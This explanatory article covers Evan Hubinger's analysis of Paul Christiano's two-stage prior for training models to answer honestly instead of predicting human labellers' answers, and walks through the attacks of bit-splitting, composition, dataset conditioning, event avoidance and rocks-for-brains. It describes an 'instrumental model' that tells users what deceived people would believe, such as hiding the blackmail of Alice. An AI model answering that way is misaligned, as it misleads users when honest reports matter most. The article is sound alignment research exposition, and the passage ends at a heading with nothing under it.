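# Evan Hubinger on training models to answer honestly instead of predicting human answers

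## Why a model might predict human answers, and Christiano's proposed remedy

Developers often teach a model to answer questions by training it on questions that people have already answered. The model can match those answers by reporting what its internal picture of the world implies or by predicting what a person would write. As long as the people are right, both methods produce the same text. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed a procedure meant to keep training from favouring the second method. Christiano is the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the proposal with him, and on 13 July 2021 published *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* on the Alignment Forum, a website for this kind of research.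 In it he restates the proposal more exactly, looks for ways it could fail and suggests partial fixes. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the same worry into a general research problem.

Christiano's example is a model that takes in several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, developers cut the video and have people answer questions about what happened after the cut. Suppose the model learns to predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and hide it so well that a person investigating would find nothing wrong. If a user asks whether Alice is in any trouble, the model can report the blackmail, or it can give the answer the deceived person would give, that Alice is fine.

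Christiano calls a model that reports the blackmail the *intended model*. It contains a world model, which represents what is happening and draws conclusions from it, and a translation between that world model and natural language. The *instrumental model* contains much the same world model but doesn't need the translation. It outputs what its world model predicts the human labellers would say. It is called instrumental because its answers are a means to a low training error, as Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that July. The two models give the same answers to every question that people answer correctly. Their answers differ when people are mistaken, which is when an honest report would be most valuable.

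A reader objected to Christiano that nobody can say which answer is the "real" one, since every answer depends on human concepts and purposes. Christiano conceded that no one has a precise general definition of answering honestly, and relied on clear cases instead. In one such case, an intruder gets into a data centre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and edits them. If a model internally represents all of this but still answers that no one entered, the answer is wrong in the ordinary sense, even if other cases are unclear. Imitating people is one mechanism that produces such answers, and Christiano wanted to remove it.

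### Two reasons training may favour imitation

According to Christiano, many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to generalise in the intended way. The intended rule, "answer as well as you can", does sound simpler than "work out what a person would say", but Christiano gave two reasons to doubt that it will be simpler for a model to learn.

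One reason training might favor the instrumental model, which predicts human answers, is that it can need less information than the intended model, which answers honestly. A world model good enough to predict events already contains a great deal about people, including those who label the data. The instrumental model only has to point to a small part of this, the text that ends up in the training set. The intended model needs rules that connect its internal representations to words. A naive version of these rules would specify the meaning of natural language a second time, even though the world model's picture of humans already implies it. If training favors models with shorter descriptions, it therefore favors the instrumental one.

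The other reason is human error. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. A trainer supplies a long list of true answers to copy and false answers to avoid, but gets one of them wrong. The rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" now fits the whole list, while "tell the truth" misses one item. With enough data, even a slight advantage like this outweighs any initial bias toward telling the truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a data pipeline that addresses this problem by marking each training statement as either a direct observation or someone's claim, so that "someone claimed x" is never treated as x. Christiano's proposal addresses the difference in description length first and the labelling errors later.

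### Hubinger's version of the two models

To compare description lengths, Hubinger considers only models with a particular structure. A model receives an input x, such as the video, and a question q. Its world model, W, turns x into a set of starting statements, a deduction procedure derives further statements from them, and an answering step uses the resulting statements to produce an answer in natural language. The part of W that predicts how people behave and answer is the human model, H. The intended model, M+, and the instrumental model, M−, differ only in the answering step. The honest step, f+, translates q into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements and translates it back. The imitating step, f−, searches the deduced statements for one of the form "the human answers a to question q about input x", and outputs a. It can treat q as a string of characters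 that a human will respond to, without interpreting it.

This structure leaves out some difficulties. Shah's newsletter describes another way for honesty to fail, in which a model first converts its knowledge into human concepts and then reasons with them, losing whatever those concepts cannot express. Hubinger's models reason in their internal language and translate at the end. Shah thought such a translation might still lose some information, but would probably keep enough to explain why an outcome was catastrophic.

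A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a different limit. A question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, and choosing among them depends on what the asker cares about, so f+ would have to do far more than translate. Hubinger replied that the training questions could be narrow and factual, and that a model that had really learned f+ on those could then handle other questions. The commenter doubted that value judgements would carry over as facts do. The analysis is most secure for closed questions, which have one correct answer given the state of the world.

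### Bits and the simplicity prior

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and k bits can single out one item among 2^k. A *simplicity prior* assigns probabilities to models before any data comes in, and gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. A model that takes k bits to specify gets a probability of about 2^−k, so each extra bit halves the probability. The *complexity* of a component, written C(·), is the number of bits needed to specify it under this prior. The *conditional complexity* C(f+ | W) is the number of further bits needed to specify f+ once W has been specified. It may be far smaller than C(f+) if W contains material that f+ can reuse.

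Hubinger imagines that training does something like selecting the most probable model given the data and some prior implicit in the network and the training method. The post mostly considers models that fit the training data perfectly, an assumption Hubinger calls "somewhat questionable" where developers stop training early. Under that assumption, M+ and M− both produce every training answer, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. A ten-bit disadvantage under the prior makes a model about a thousand times less probable. In Christiano's illustration below, the disadvantage is 9,000 bits.

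Hubinger tests a prior with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior that developers could plausibly realise in machine learning, along with a way of building the intended model that should have a high probability under it. The attacker then tries to construct a model that does not implement the intended algorithm and to show that the prior gives it a higher probability. The attacker may make any reasonable assumptions about how complex the various parts are, so the defender's prior should hold up even if the facts about complexity are unfavourable.

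The first prior tested is a plain simplicity prior, to find out whether there is a problem to solve. Both models contain W and the same deduction procedure, so those bits cancel, leaving C(f+ | W) and C(f− | W) to compare. Without W, f+ is clearly longer than f−, because it needs a complete map from the internal language to natural language. But a world model that includes humans has to include a lot about how they talk, and if f+ can use that, its extra length may vanish.

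Hubinger's answer is "Maybe", with a lean towards yes. In two cases the answer would be no. In the first, the world model represents people at a low level, as networks of neurons. Simulating them would produce fluent speech, but the simulation contains no separate table of meanings that f+ could consult, so f+ needs its own bits to specify language all over again. In the second, H is more abstract and does contain a procedure by which people get from facts to sentences, perhaps sharing some of its bits with the model's own deduction procedure. To predict real people, though, this procedure has to include their mistakes. Suppose that people say "nobody entered" whenever the surveillance logs are clean. Copying the whole procedure is the way to build f+ with the fewest bits, but the resulting f+ gives the same wrong answer about the data centre as f−, and correcting it would take extra bits.

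The two cases show that the plain prior can fail under assumptions that are not far-fetched. They don't prove that ordinary training fails, and Hubinger gives no estimate of how likely they are and no measurements of real networks. In the attacker-defender game, showing that the prior can fail in this way is enough, so Hubinger assumes from then on that it is insufficient.

### Making the honest answer pay for itself

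In the intended model, language appears twice, once inside the human model and once in the translation. Christiano's remedy is to specify language once, in the translation, and then infer much of the human model from it.

The proposed network has two output heads, which are final stages that turn the shared computation into an answer. One head gives the honest answer and the other predicts the human one. A *two-stage prior* generates the parameters in two groups. The first group, θ1, contains both heads and part of the world model, but no facts about how people answer questions. The second group, θ2, contains the rest, including those facts. One draws θ1 from a simplicity prior, then redraws θ2 until the two heads give the same answers on the whole training set, a requirement called the *agreement condition*. This condition only makes sense if the labellers are right about every question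 in the training set, since otherwise the honest answer would differ from an accurate prediction of the human one.

Christiano illustrates the effect with invented numbers. The world model takes around a trillion bits, the honest head takes 10,000, and the human-predicting head takes 1,000.

| Model | Bits before the agreement condition | Bits in the rest of the world model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
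| Human-predicting head only, ordinary prior | | | N + 1,000 |
| Honest head only, ordinary prior | | | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no discarding | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, two-stage prior | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 − 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

Two heads without the agreement condition are worse than either head alone. The gain comes entirely from discarding draws that fail a test. If only one draw in 1,024 passes, discarding the rest makes each passing draw 1,024 times as probable, so it takes 10 fewer bits to specify. In general, the reduction in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of draws that pass.

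With θ1 fixed, the honest head already uses language correctly, but the human model is still unspecified. A randomly drawn human model will nearly always describe people who talk nonsense, so the heads will disagree. They agree only if the simulated people use words correctly on the training questions, and if those questions are varied enough, that is nearly the same as using words correctly in general. Christiano supposes that a random human model produces correct usage about as often as a random answering step does. The honest head takes 10,000 bits to specify, so a random answering step succeeds with probability 2^−10,000. The fraction of human models that agree with the honest head is therefore also about 2^−10,000, which saves 10,000 bits.

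A model with two human-predicting heads gets no comparable reduction, because its heads agree whatever the simulated people are like. The agreement condition therefore discards no draws, and the model's total remains N + 1,000.

Christiano's proposal depends heavily on the supposition about random human models. He gives an extreme case in which the supposition fails, where the world model starts from the big bang and follows physics until language users evolve. Correct usage might be quite common among the people in such worlds, in which case agreement would be less surprising and save fewer bits. Christiano thought he could handle these cases by combining the method with iterated amplification, but he did not work this out. Iterated amplification is another of his proposals, in which people use AI assistants to answer harder questions than they could alone.

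At best, this step makes the honest head as likely as the one that predicts human answers. The second stage can always force agreement by building a copy of the honest head into the part of the network that it fills in, for instance inside the simulated human. The copy takes roughly 10,000 bits to specify, as the original did. At least about one draw in 2^10,000 will therefore agree, however demanding the training questions are, so the saving cannot exceed the number of bits needed to specify the honest head. Christiano therefore did not expect this step to favor the intended model.

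A commenter suggested to Hubinger that drawing parameters in two stages amounted to having one head and copying it. Hubinger replied that this would be true of a one-stage procedure. With two stages, θ1 is penalized for the complexity of stating the condition on θ2, but θ2 is not penalized for the complexity of satisfying it. Under a plain simplicity prior, a model could in principle exploit the same regularity by storing θ1 and a rule that θ2 must make the heads agree. But it would then have to search for a suitable θ2 each time it answered a question, which would make it hopelessly slow. Christiano's procedure moves that search into training. Exact training would still require a computationally intensive inner search for each candidate θ1, but Christiano hoped to approximate it by alternately updating the two groups of parameters, much as developers train generative adversarial networks,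 in which two networks learn against each other.

### The rest of Christiano's proposal

With the two models level, training could still produce either, so the proposal has a second step that gives the intended model an advantage. Developers would label data with a simple process, in which a person just answers the question, and a careful process, in which people combine camera footage, answers from many witnesses and help from other AI systems to catch errors in the simple answers. The agreement condition applies only to a small dataset on which the simple answers are correct, but the model also has to fit a larger dataset that includes some of the corrected errors. A model that predicts the simple process doesn't fit the larger dataset. One that predicts the careful process does, but Christiano supposes that this process takes 2,000 bits to specify instead of 1,000, which brings the total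 to N + 2,000. An honest head paired with a head that predicts the simple process still totals N + 1,000, so it has the advantage. Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic".

The third step deals with errors that even the careful process misses. People would compare pairs of the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy, and would judge only when they were confident that one was better. Some errors would remain, but not all of them do damage. If a chair is hidden behind another and the labellers miscount, the bad label pushes training towards imitation only if the model can tell that the chair is there and why people overlooked it. Christiano had ideas for using the model to expose such cases, but no finished method. He presented the whole proposal as work in progress and thought its specifics were fairly unlikely to hold up over the long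 term.

Hubinger's post considers only the two-stage prior. He assumes a dataset on which M+ and M− both answer perfectly, and he gives the defender the modest goal of making M+ about as probable as M−.

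## Hubinger's formal version and three ways it fails

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* restates Christiano's two-stage prior as a recipe for drawing a model at random. If p is a simplicity prior and D is the training data, the recipe is:

θ1 ~ p(θ1)

θ2 ~ p(θ2 | θ1), keeping only values for which the two heads agree on every question in D

Here ~ means a random draw from the distribution on its right, and p(θ2 | θ1) is the simplicity prior on θ2 once θ1 is available. Hubinger requires complete agreement, while Christiano also had a softer version that penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it. The difference matters only when someone turns the prior into a training method.

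In the outcome the defender wants, θ1 contains f+, f− and the world model without its human model (W−H), and θ2 supplies the missing human model, H. In the instrumental model Hubinger uses for comparison, θ1 contains everything, both heads compute f−, and θ2 is empty.

### The test for whether honesty pays for itself

The bits for each model add up as follows, leaving out the deduction procedure that both contain:

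C(M−) = C(W−H) + C(H) + C(f−)

C(M+) = C(W−H) + C(f+) + C(f−) + C(H | agreement)

C(H | agreement) is the number of bits needed to single out the correct human model among those that make the two heads agree. After the shared terms cancel, M+ is at least as probable as M− if

C(f+) ≤ C(H) − C(H | agreement)

The left side is the number of bits needed to specify the honest answering step. That step now comes before H in the recipe, so it cannot reuse what H contains about language, and θ1 has to specify all of that information. The right side is the number of bits saved by requiring agreement. Like Christiano, Hubinger argues that the two sides should be about equal, because agreement determines how the simulated people use language, which is what f+ had to specify. Hubinger calls this the "basic intuition" and doesn't prove it.

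The saving is log2(1/F) bits, where F is the fraction of randomly drawn human models that make the heads agree. Finding F is impractical because it means adding up the probabilities of all the human models that pass, so Hubinger approximates the saving by the complexity of the simplest such model.

This approximation can only be too high. If the simplest passing human model takes k bits, it has a probability of about 2^−k, so F is at least 2^−k and the saving is at most k bits. Every other human model that passes raises F and lowers the saving. With 1,024 passing models of k bits each, the saving is only k − 10 bits. Christiano conjectured that the approximation is never off by more than a constant factor. Hubinger found this "not necessarily very comforting" without a proof or an estimate of the factor.

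An upper bound helps the attacker more than the defender. An attacker can show that the saving is too small by finding a passing human model with fewer bits than f+. A defender has to do more than show that no such model exists, because many slightly longer models might pass and reduce the saving.

### Why two stages change the ranking

Let a be a value of θ1, b a value of θ2, and G the event that the pair passes the agreement condition. A one-stage procedure would draw a and b together, and redraw both until a pair passes. Each passing pair would then have probability p(a,b)/p(G). Because p(G) is the same for every pair, the passing pairs would stay in the same order of probability.

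In the two-stage procedure, one keeps a and redraws only b. The probability that belonged to failing values of b goes to the passing values with the same a, and a surviving pair ends up with

p(a,b) / p(G | a)

This divisor depends on a. Suppose the intended model starts out 32 times less probable than the instrumental one. If every b passes with the instrumental model's a, that model's probability doesn't change. If only one b in 32 passes with the intended model's a, that model's probability rises 32-fold and the two become equally probable.

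The commenter on Hubinger's post who likened the procedure to copying a single head also worked out that it would square the prior on heads. Two heads agree only if the procedure generates the same function twice, so a function's probability is proportional to the square of its probability under the original prior. This would make the existing preference for simple heads twice as strong and leave the prior on the world model unchanged.

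Hubinger agreed that this describes the draws in which θ1 fixes the shared part of the network and θ2 fills in the heads. In the intended model, θ1 instead fixes two different heads and leaves a gap in the shared part, and the heads agree only if θ2 fills that gap with a human model that uses language competently. The heads, f+ and f−, are still different functions. They would usually produce different answers from an arbitrary set of deduced statements, but they produce the same answers when the statements come from a world model with the right people in it. Hubinger added that the complexity argument would fail if the heads belonged to separate networks with no shared parameters.

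The commenter then worried that a model built this way could answer only as well as a person. For example, if the user knows no German and asks what a German phrase means, the model might have to say that it doesn't know. Hubinger replied that the heads need to agree only where people understand the question. In this version, the developers ensure that through their choice of training data. On other questions, f+ is free to give a better answer. The commenter accepted the accounting but saw no particular reason to expect the saving to be large enough, and left the question open, so the size of the saving is still an assumption.

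### A condition that any model can choose

Only the comparison between the two heads matters to the prior, so Hubinger replaces them with an answer head, f, and a yes/no check, f?, which must be true on all the training data. In the original proposal, f? checks whether f+ and f− give the same answer. One can also turn any check back into two heads by having the second head copy the first when the check is true and give a different answer when it is false.

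Under this prior, developers require f? to be true, but θ1 determines what f? computes. Any model can therefore impose any condition on θ2 by using the bits needed to state it. If a condition takes 100 bits to state and one draw in 2^5,000 satisfies it, the model has a net gain of 4,900 bits. The condition need not concern honesty, so an instrumental model can do the same. The plain M− is then no longer the most dangerous rival, and the defender has to worry about every short condition that few world models satisfy.

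### Bit-splitting

The test above leaves out one possible penalty on M+. The argument depends on a particular division of the parameters, with the heads and W−H in θ1 and the human model in θ2, and the prior may favour a different one. Hubinger first assumed that this penalty was about zero, but warned that the assumption "seems quite suspect". He calls this difficulty the *bit-splitting problem*.

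Even a few extra bits would matter because, as Christiano had pointed out, the saving can at best equal C(f+). If the division itself takes 500 bits, M+ ends up 500 bits behind.

The problem comes from how Christiano modelled the prior in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He treated training as if it penalised the squared distance that parameters move, with θ1 starting from the network's initial values and θ2 starting from θ1. If a parameter has to move from 0 to 2, moving it all the way in one stage gives a penalty of 2², or 4, while moving it by 1 in each stage gives 1² + 1², or 2. The prior therefore favours making half of every change in each stage, but the argument works only if the honest head is complete after the first stage and the facts about people arrive in the second. In the comments, Christiano gave this as one reason he did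 not particularly believe this formulation would work.

If the penalty is on the absolute distance, the parameter's total penalty is 2 however the stages divide the move, and the problem goes away. Hubinger didn't think this was a great model of real networks either. He argued that bit-splitting depends on which simplicity prior a network implicitly has, and that some plausible priors don't produce it.

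Hubinger suggested fixing this with a network whose size can change during training and a penalty proportional to its size. Both θ1 and θ2 could then become as large as necessary. Moving the human model from θ1 to θ2 would shrink θ1 by as much as it enlarged θ2, so the total penalty would stay the same. He wrote that this change "doesn't seem too difficult to make", but did not describe how to train the network.

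A commenter on Christiano's post proposed instead putting only the two heads in θ1 and the entire world model in θ2. Hubinger uses a similar arrangement in the next two attacks, for both the instrumental model and the defender's replies to it. Those attacks therefore don't depend on finding the right place to split the world model.

### Composition

A world model can contradict itself, for example by implying both that Alice is on the train and that she is at home. An attacker can build an instrumental model in which θ1 contains f− and a check that the deduced statements are logically consistent, while θ2 contains all of W. The prior then discards every world model that leads to a contradiction on the training data, so θ2 needs bits only to choose among the world models that remain. If the check takes fewer bits to state than it saves, this model beats both the ordinary instrumental model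 and the intended model, which at best tied with the ordinary one.

The defender can respond by giving the intended model the same check. Its f? is now true only if the world model is consistent and the honest and human-predicting answers agree. Both models contain the consistency check, so its cost cancels, and the new test is

C(f+) ≤ C(W | consistency) − C(W | consistency and agreement)

The right side is now only what agreement saves after consistency has narrowed down the world models, rather than everything agreement would save on its own. The two conditions may overlap. A world model might contain general facts about how people use words as well as predictions of what particular people will say. Requiring these to fit together would rule out some of the human models that agreement would also rule out. The saving that is supposed to offset the complexity of f+ therefore has to add up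 properly with any other saving a model can get from its check, and Hubinger calls this the *composition problem*.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. As in Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits, the human-predicting head takes 1,000, and the two heads together take 11,000. Suppose consistency saves 5,000 bits and agreement saves 10,000, but 3,000 of those bits are counted in both, so together they save 12,000. The table leaves out the few bits needed to state the consistency check.

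| Model | Condition | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | None | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Agreement | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Instrumental | Consistency | 1,000 | 5,000 | N − 4,000 |
| Intended | Consistency and agreement | 11,000 | 12,000 | N − 1,000 |

The two models have equal totals without the consistency check, but with it the intended model's total is 3,000 bits higher, which makes it 2^3,000 times less probable. That difference is equal to the overlap between the conditions. If they had nothing in common, the intended model would save 15,000 bits and reach N − 4,000, the same total as the other model. The size of the overlap for a real world model is unknown, and Hubinger says only that it is "far from obvious" that the intended model still breaks even.

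The overlap hurts the intended model because θ1 has to specify f+ in full before the consistency condition takes effect, so f+ has to repeat whatever consistency would determine about language. Hubinger suggests drawing the parameters in more than two stages, with as many successive rounds of conditions as necessary. An early round would require consistency. A later round would specify f+, which could use what consistency had already determined, and would then require agreement.

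In the invented example, f+ might then take 7,000 bits instead of 10,000. The two heads would take 8,000 bits, while consistency would save 5,000 and agreement another 7,000. The total would be N − 4,000, the same as for the instrumental model. This requires consistency to shorten f+ by as much as it reduces the saving from agreement, and Hubinger was not convinced that it would. He said the procedure was not fully worked out and warned that its existence conditions, which require that some suitable parameter setting exists, could be extremely difficult to implement in machine learning. Still, he thought that getting the problem into this form would be major progress.

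### Dataset conditioning

The most damaging condition Hubinger found uses the training inputs. Suppose every input can be split into two parts so that a good world model can predict one from the other. For a video, these might be the first few days of footage and the footage that follows. The attacker again puts the entire world model in θ2 and uses f− to answer questions. This time f? is true only if the world model assigns probability 1 to the second part of an input given the first.

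This condition takes few bits to state, because θ1 doesn't have to describe the inputs. The prior already refers to them by requiring f? to be true on all of D. But few world models can satisfy the condition. To predict what the cameras will record, a world model needs to represent the people in front of them, including what they say and write. The condition could therefore determine most of W, probably along with natural language, and the instrumental model would get all of that without using bits to specify it.

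In ordinary Bayesian learning, the prior is set before the data are used, and the data then shift probability towards the models that fit. Christiano's two-stage prior already uses the data to set each model's prior probability. Hubinger describes this as leaking information about the dataset into the prior, and calls the result the *dataset conditioning problem*.

If the defender adds the same prediction check to the intended model, the test has the same form as before:

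C(f+) ≤ C(W | prediction) − C(W | prediction and agreement)

Now the right side may be close to zero. A world model that predicts the footage correctly already contains people who use words correctly, so requiring agreement rules out very little more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agreement saves 500 further bits instead of 10,000. The intended model's heads take 10,000 more bits to specify than the instrumental model's single head, so the intended model ends up 9,500 bits behind. Without the human-predicting head and the agreement condition, it would be only 9,000 bits behind, as it was under the ordinary prior.

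Successive rounds of conditioning don't obviously help here. If an early round settles the whole world model, a later round has to specify f+ given W, and success depends on whether W makes f+ short enough. Hubinger had already asked this question about the plain simplicity prior, before adding any conditions, and had decided not to rely on a favourable answer.

Hubinger called dataset conditioning "probably the most fatal" of the attacks on Christiano's version, but he also thought it had the most promising fix. The fix is to remove the dataset from the prior and require f? to be true on every possible input.

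## Requiring agreement on every possible input

The dataset-less version in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* changes one line of the recipe. If X is the set of all possible inputs and Q is the set of all possible questions, the recipe becomes:

θ1 ~ p(θ1)

θ2 ~ p(θ2 | θ1), keeping only values for which f? is true for every x in X and every q in Q

The training data still matter, but only after the prior is set, when training favours the models that answer the training questions correctly.

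Nobody can check every possible video, so Hubinger suggested an adversarial setup like the one in generative adversarial networks, in which a second network searches for inputs that make f? false and the main network learns to eliminate them. Hubinger called this non-trivial but hoped it was doable.

### Excusing questions that people can't answer

In the original version, developers could pick training questions that people answer correctly. Requiring the two heads to agree on every possible input would also cover the blackmail that no investigator would discover and the data centre with the edited logs. Either the honest head would then have to repeat what deceived people believe, or the simulated people would have to see through every deception, which real people can't do. The commenter who had asked about German phrases similarly argued that, under full agreement, the world model could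 never reach a conclusion that matters for a decision and that a person would have missed. The commenter thought this would be hard to enforce and would make the model much less capable.

Hubinger therefore requires agreement only where a person ought to get the answer right. The intended model contains a test, H_understands, which takes the input, the question and the deduced statements and returns true or false. Its check is now:

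f? = (f+ and f− give the same answer) or (H_understands is false)

If the video shows Alice boarding a train in plain view, H_understands is true and the heads must agree about it. If the video shows edited surveillance logs, H_understands is false, so f? is true whatever the heads answer, and the honest head can report the intruder.

H_understands must test whether a person *should* understand, not whether the person *does*. The model's only standard for a correct human answer is whether f− matches f+, so testing whether the simulated person actually answers correctly would reduce the condition to "the heads agree whenever they agree". Every human model satisfies that, so the condition would rule out none of them and save no bits.

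Since H_understands belongs in θ1 along with the heads, the defender has to count its bits as well:

C(f+) + C(H_understands) ≤ C(H) − C(H | agreement wherever H_understands is true)

The commenter asked why θ1 wouldn't make f? true everywhere, which takes far fewer bits than H_understands. Hubinger replied that this describes the instrumental model, M−. M− doesn't need f+ or H_understands, but θ2 then has to specify the whole human model with no help from the condition. The inequality determines which of the two models is more probable.

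This test is harder to meet than the original one. Christiano had argued that the saving can at best equal the bits needed for the honest head, in which case the inequality can hold only if H_understands takes almost no bits. Hubinger at first assumed that it does, reasoning that it should be simple to state using parts the model already has, but he called the assumption "somewhat sketchy". A small shortfall might not matter in practice. Hubinger's analysis leaves out the later step with two labelling processes, which in Christiano's illustration gives the honest model a 1,000-bit advantage over its nearest rival, enough to cover a test of a few hundred bits.

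### Telling real inputs from possible ones

The dataset-less version is meant to stop dataset conditioning, in which the instrumental model required θ2 to predict the second part of every training video from the first. It doesn't help with bit-splitting or composition.

Over all possible videos, no world model can meet that requirement. The same opening footage could be followed by any ending at all, including static, and a world model can't assign probability 1 to every ending. The attacker therefore has to exempt inputs that would never occur:

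f? = (is_real is false) or (the world model predicts the second part of the input from the first)

Now θ1 has to specify is_real, a test of whether an input could really turn up. Hubinger thought it plausible, but did not prove, that this would take about as many bits as the world model, W. A model has to know how the world behaves to distinguish a genuine recording from a merely possible one. In Christiano's illustration, W takes about N bits. The prediction condition can't save more than that, so if is_real also takes about N bits, the attacker gains nothing.

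The attacker might need only a short test that picks out some inputs with a real origin, rather than a perfect test of reality. Hubinger found a candidate in cryptographic signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Suppose the training data include a public key and some documents signed with it. The attacker replaces is_real with is_signed, which is true if the input has a valid signature under that key. Checking a signature is a fixed calculation that requires no knowledge of the world, yet the signed documents that exist are ones somebody chose to write.

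How much this saves depends on the network that searches for violations. A perfect adversary could produce a valid signature for any text, including nonsense nobody wrote. The signature would then carry no information about the real documents, and the attacker would save no bits. A more realistic adversary can't forge signatures but can copy signed documents from the training data. The condition then applies in practice only to those documents, so θ2 has to predict them perfectly. If people wrote them in ordinary language, predicting them also determines much about how people use words.

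The defender can add the same signature condition to the intended model, but this brings back the composition problem, because the signed documents and the agreement condition determine some of the same facts about language.

Hubinger's fix is to keep the training data from the adversary. With no signed documents to copy and no way to forge one, the adversary would never produce an input that tests the signature condition, so the attacker would save nothing. Hubinger worried that this might make the prior "essentially unimplementable in machine learning". It would also make the adversary's other job harder, which is to find scenes that a person should understand but on which the two heads disagree. It isn't clear how a network that has never seen any footage would come up with them.

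### What a person should understand

Hubinger calls the difficulty of specifying H_understands the *understandability checking problem*. The shortest version of H_understands compares f+ with f−, which makes the condition empty. Another version would use is_real and require agreement on every real input. But Hubinger's answer to dataset conditioning works only if is_real takes a very large number of bits, so the defender can't also treat it as a test that takes few bits. It would also be the wrong test, since real people are sometimes deceived.

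The defender needs something in between, a short rule for what a person in a given situation should be able to work out. The rule might depend, for instance, on whether the person clearly saw the relevant events and knew the words in the question. Each part of such a rule adds bits to its description, and the rule has to work on strange inputs as well as ordinary ones.

Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but of the remaining problems he considered this the most likely to turn out not to be one, because intuitively a simple test in terms of the model's existing parts "should exist". He didn't say what the test would be. If he is right, the prior needs no further changes.

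### People who avoid complicated events

In the next attack, the attacker keeps the defender's θ1 and changes only the human model in θ2. The attacker picks an event that never happens in the training data and deletes the parts of the human model needed only to predict what people would do if it happened. The attacker then makes a small addition that causes the simulated people to act so that the event never happens. Hubinger calls this the *event-avoidance problem*.

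His example is a person who lives for a million years. It might take many bits to specify what such a person would do, while a human model in which nobody ever chooses to live that long could be much shorter. Suppose the behaviour takes 3,000 bits to specify and the rule that nobody chooses to live that long takes 40. The altered human model is then 2,960 bits shorter than the correct one. It still fits the training data, and the heads no longer have to agree about million-year-old people because the world model never predicts any.

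The honest head in this model still translates the world model's statements faithfully, but some of those statements are false. If a user asked whether anyone would choose to live for a million years, the model would answer no, because the prior favours a world in which nobody does. Hubinger thought this attack probably also works against Christiano's original proposal, but is much worse when the condition covers all possible inputs.

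Christiano had already noticed a version of this problem in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Training can bring the heads into agreement by making the world simple, so that every question has a simple answer. His remedy is a *stop-gradient*. Neural networks learn by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and then changing the parameters to reduce it. A stop-gradient makes this calculation treat some quantity as a constant, in this case the honest answer. Training could then reduce disagreement by making the predicted human answer more accurate, but the calculation would not count any reduction that came from changing the world to make the honest answer easier to match.

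Christiano thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with this change, but he felt "very uneasy" about it. The change made the whole algorithm harder to reason about, and he saw no way to do the same thing when searching over programs instead of adjusting a network. He thought the best hope might be to measure simplicity over individual training steps, without trying to compress the finished model as a whole.

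Hubinger turned the stop-gradient back into a procedure for drawing models at random, so that he could again compare numbers of bits. The model gets a third head, a guard, which decides whether the agreement check applies to a question. In the intended model, the guard is H_understands. The procedure draws one set of parameters from a simplicity prior, then draws a second set uniformly, under a condition that involves both sets. It uses the first set wherever the stop-gradient would hold something constant and the second set everywhere else. The honest answer therefore comes from the first set and the predicted human answer from the second. Making the people in the first set's human model avoid an event no longer helps the second set meet the condition, because the second set has its own human model.

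Hubinger calculated that this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage against event avoidance. That is enough when avoiding an event takes only slightly fewer bits than describing it, but not in the invented example above, where 40 bits replace 3,000. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor as large as necessary, but hadn't done the analysis. The calculation depends on agreement saving exactly enough bits to cover f+, which the next attack contradicts.

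The uniform draw is the hardest part to carry out. Hubinger said it was "probably impossible to do in a neural network setting". One can in principle draw uniformly from a network's finite set of possible parameter settings, but this still favours simple functions, because many settings produce the same simple function, while a complicated function may have very few. Hubinger hoped, and intuitively expected, that an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect as his procedure, but he admitted that he had no strong justification for this. The factor of two therefore applies to an idealised procedure and may not hold for a network that developers can train.

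### Humans with rocks for brains

The last attack exploits the fact that H_understands depends on the human model. H_understands examines statements from the complete world model, which includes whatever people θ2 supplies. If θ2 supplies people who understand nothing, H_understands is false for every question. The condition is then true for every question, even if the heads never agree. Hubinger calls this the *rocks for brains problem*.

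Such a human model isn't a serious rival by itself, because a world full of people who understand nothing doesn't fit the training data. The problem is that it's so short, and the length of the simplest human model that passes the condition limits how many bits the condition can save. If a person who understands nothing takes 50 bits to specify, the condition can save at most about 50 bits.

With Christiano's invented figures, the totals are:

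| Model | Bits for the heads and H_understands | Most bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-predicting head only | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest head only, ordinary prior | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Intended model, as the defender hoped | 11,000 + C(H_understands) | 10,000 | N + 1,000 + C(H_understands) |
| Intended model, given a 50-bit empty human | 11,000 + C(H_understands) | 50 | N + 10,950 + C(H_understands) |

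The intended model is at least 9,950 bits behind the human-predicting one. Under the ordinary prior, the honest head was 9,000 bits behind, so the extra machinery has widened the gap. Christiano's 1,000-bit advantage from better labels is far too small to close a gap of at least 9,950 bits.

The original version didn't have this problem because it had no exemption for questions that people don't understand. The heads had to agree on every training question, and a person who understands nothing would get those questions wrong.

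A variant of the attack does fit the training data. The output head is f+, so the model needs to represent people accurately only to answer questions about them. An attacker can keep the parts of the human model that matter for those questions and use an empty human for everything else. The simulated people would then behave normally but have no general beliefs about things like chairs or the weather, unless those beliefs affected an answer about people. Hubinger argued that telling the two kinds of question apart should take few bits, since it only requires checking whether the world model uses its human model. Leaving out everything else that people believe could save a great many bits.

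### A test for basic facts

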